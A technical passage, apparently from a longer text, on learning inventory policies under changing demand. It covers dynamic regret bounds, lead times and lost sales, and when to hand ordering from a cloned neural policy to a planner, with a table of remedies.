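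Online learning theory describes how much loss these delays must cause. The DAgger guarantee used regret against the best single policy, which may perform poorly when demand changes. *Online Inventory Optimization in Non-Stationary Environment* (Ichikawa, Takemura and Matsuoka, 2026) illustrates this with steadily rising demand. Suppose demand rises from 1 to 100 over 100 days, and each day's loss is the difference between stock and demand. The best fixed stock level is 50, with a total loss of 2,500. A stock level that follows demand has no loss, so a learner could match the best fixed level and still do badly.

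Dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence of stock levels that can change every day:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the learner's level, $u_t$ the level it is compared with, and $\ell_t$ the day's loss. The difficulty depends on the path length $P_T$, the total distance that the comparison levels move. A single step from 72 to 102 has a path length of 30, while ten moves between those levels have a path length of 300.

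A warehouse adds a complication because it cannot remove excess stock until customers buy it. Ichikawa and colleagues measure this with the sell-out period $L_{\max}$, the number of days within which every product is sure to sell a full warehouse's worth of stock. Their algorithm first chooses an ideal stock level without considering what is already on the shelves, then moves it to the nearest level the warehouse can reach. Apart from logarithmic factors, its dynamic regret grows no faster than

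$$\sqrt{L_{\max}\,T\,(1+P_T)}.$$

If products take four times as long to sell out, the bound doubles. The average daily regret shrinks over time only if the path length grows more slowly than the number of days, so the bound is of little use when the best level swings widely every day. The result also assumes that orders arrive by the next day.

Amiri and colleagues allow longer lead times and measure change by the number of stretches $S$ in which demand stays the same. If customers wait, their algorithm's regret grows roughly as $(L+1)\sqrt{ST}$, even when $S$ isn't given in advance. The algorithm uses change detection, which they say has worked better in experiments than discounting or sliding windows. *The Nonstationary Newsvendor* instead measures change by the total movement in the demand level, which suits gradual drift as well as jumps.

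Learning is harder when customers leave instead of waiting for stock. With backlog, demand records show what any target would have cost. With lost sales, they show how a lower target would have performed, but not how much more a higher one would have sold. When orders arrive immediately, the algorithm by Amiri and colleagues occasionally tries the highest target to check for missed demand. With a lead time, such trials would keep interrupting its cost estimates, and its regret bound grows as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$, even when $S$ is known. Over a period eight times as long, a $T^{2/3}$ bound becomes four times as large, compared with about 2.8 times for a $\sqrt T$ bound.

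These guarantees apply to algorithms that choose base-stock levels, not to a neural network that a firm retrains, but the missing sales affect both. A firm could briefly overstock a few products to measure true demand before it asks the expert for new labels.

### Handing orders to a planner

If demand moves outside the training range, a rolling-horizon planner can place the orders while the builder prepares a new clone. The handover needs three rules:

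1. A trigger, such as a forecast above the highest level at which the clone passed its closed-loop tests.
2. A demand forecast for the planner that doesn't depend on the clone's training data.
3. A condition for returning control, such as ten consecutive days inside the tested range, so that control doesn't switch back and forth.

The trigger should be based on tests as well as the limits of the training data. The network trained by Temizöz and colleagues coped with demand slightly beyond its training range, but on average it did worse than a simple rule once demand was 25 percent above the limit. This result supports having a fallback but isn't a test of one. The success of a handover would depend on the planner and how quickly the trigger responds.

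In the example, a trigger that fired at the first high demand would prevent the clone's permanent backlog. Waiting ten days for a statistical alarm would cost about 1,500 more. If the planner is nearly as good as the clone in normal conditions, a false alarm wastes little except computing time, so the firm can use a sensitive trigger. But a planner whose forecast simply extends the latest demand would still overreact to a one-period jump.

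Computing time limits how many products can switch to a planner at the same time. Barati and Hu's stochastic program takes about a third of a second per decision for their network. At that speed, one processor could make 10,000 decisions in about an hour, but a million would take about four days. A planner can handle a few hundred products with unusual demand, but an event that affects the whole range would require many more processors or a simpler fallback. An order-up-to rule with a current forecast takes almost no time to compute and avoids the fixed-target failure.

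The table matches common situations to a remedy. Where two are listed, the first can begin while the builder prepares the second.

| Demand change | Expert labels | Computing time available | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels and seasons vary within a known range | Cheap, from an optimiser | Hours or days before deployment | Train across the range and give the clone current demand estimates |
| A trend or lasting change that a forecast can follow | Expensive or unavailable | Very little | Clone periods of cover or another target that moves with the forecast |
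| A planned promotion | A few from planners | Hours | Add the promotion to the inputs and train further on planners' decisions |
| Demand that falls after stockouts | Not needed | Days, with a simulator that includes the effect | Tune the clone with rewards |
| A lasting change outside the training range | Cheap | Overnight | Use a planner, then run new DAgger rounds |
| A lasting change outside the training range | Expensive | Seconds per decision | Keep the planner in charge and label selected states |
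| A sudden change in most products at once | Expensive | Milliseconds per decision | Use an order-up-to rule with a current forecast |
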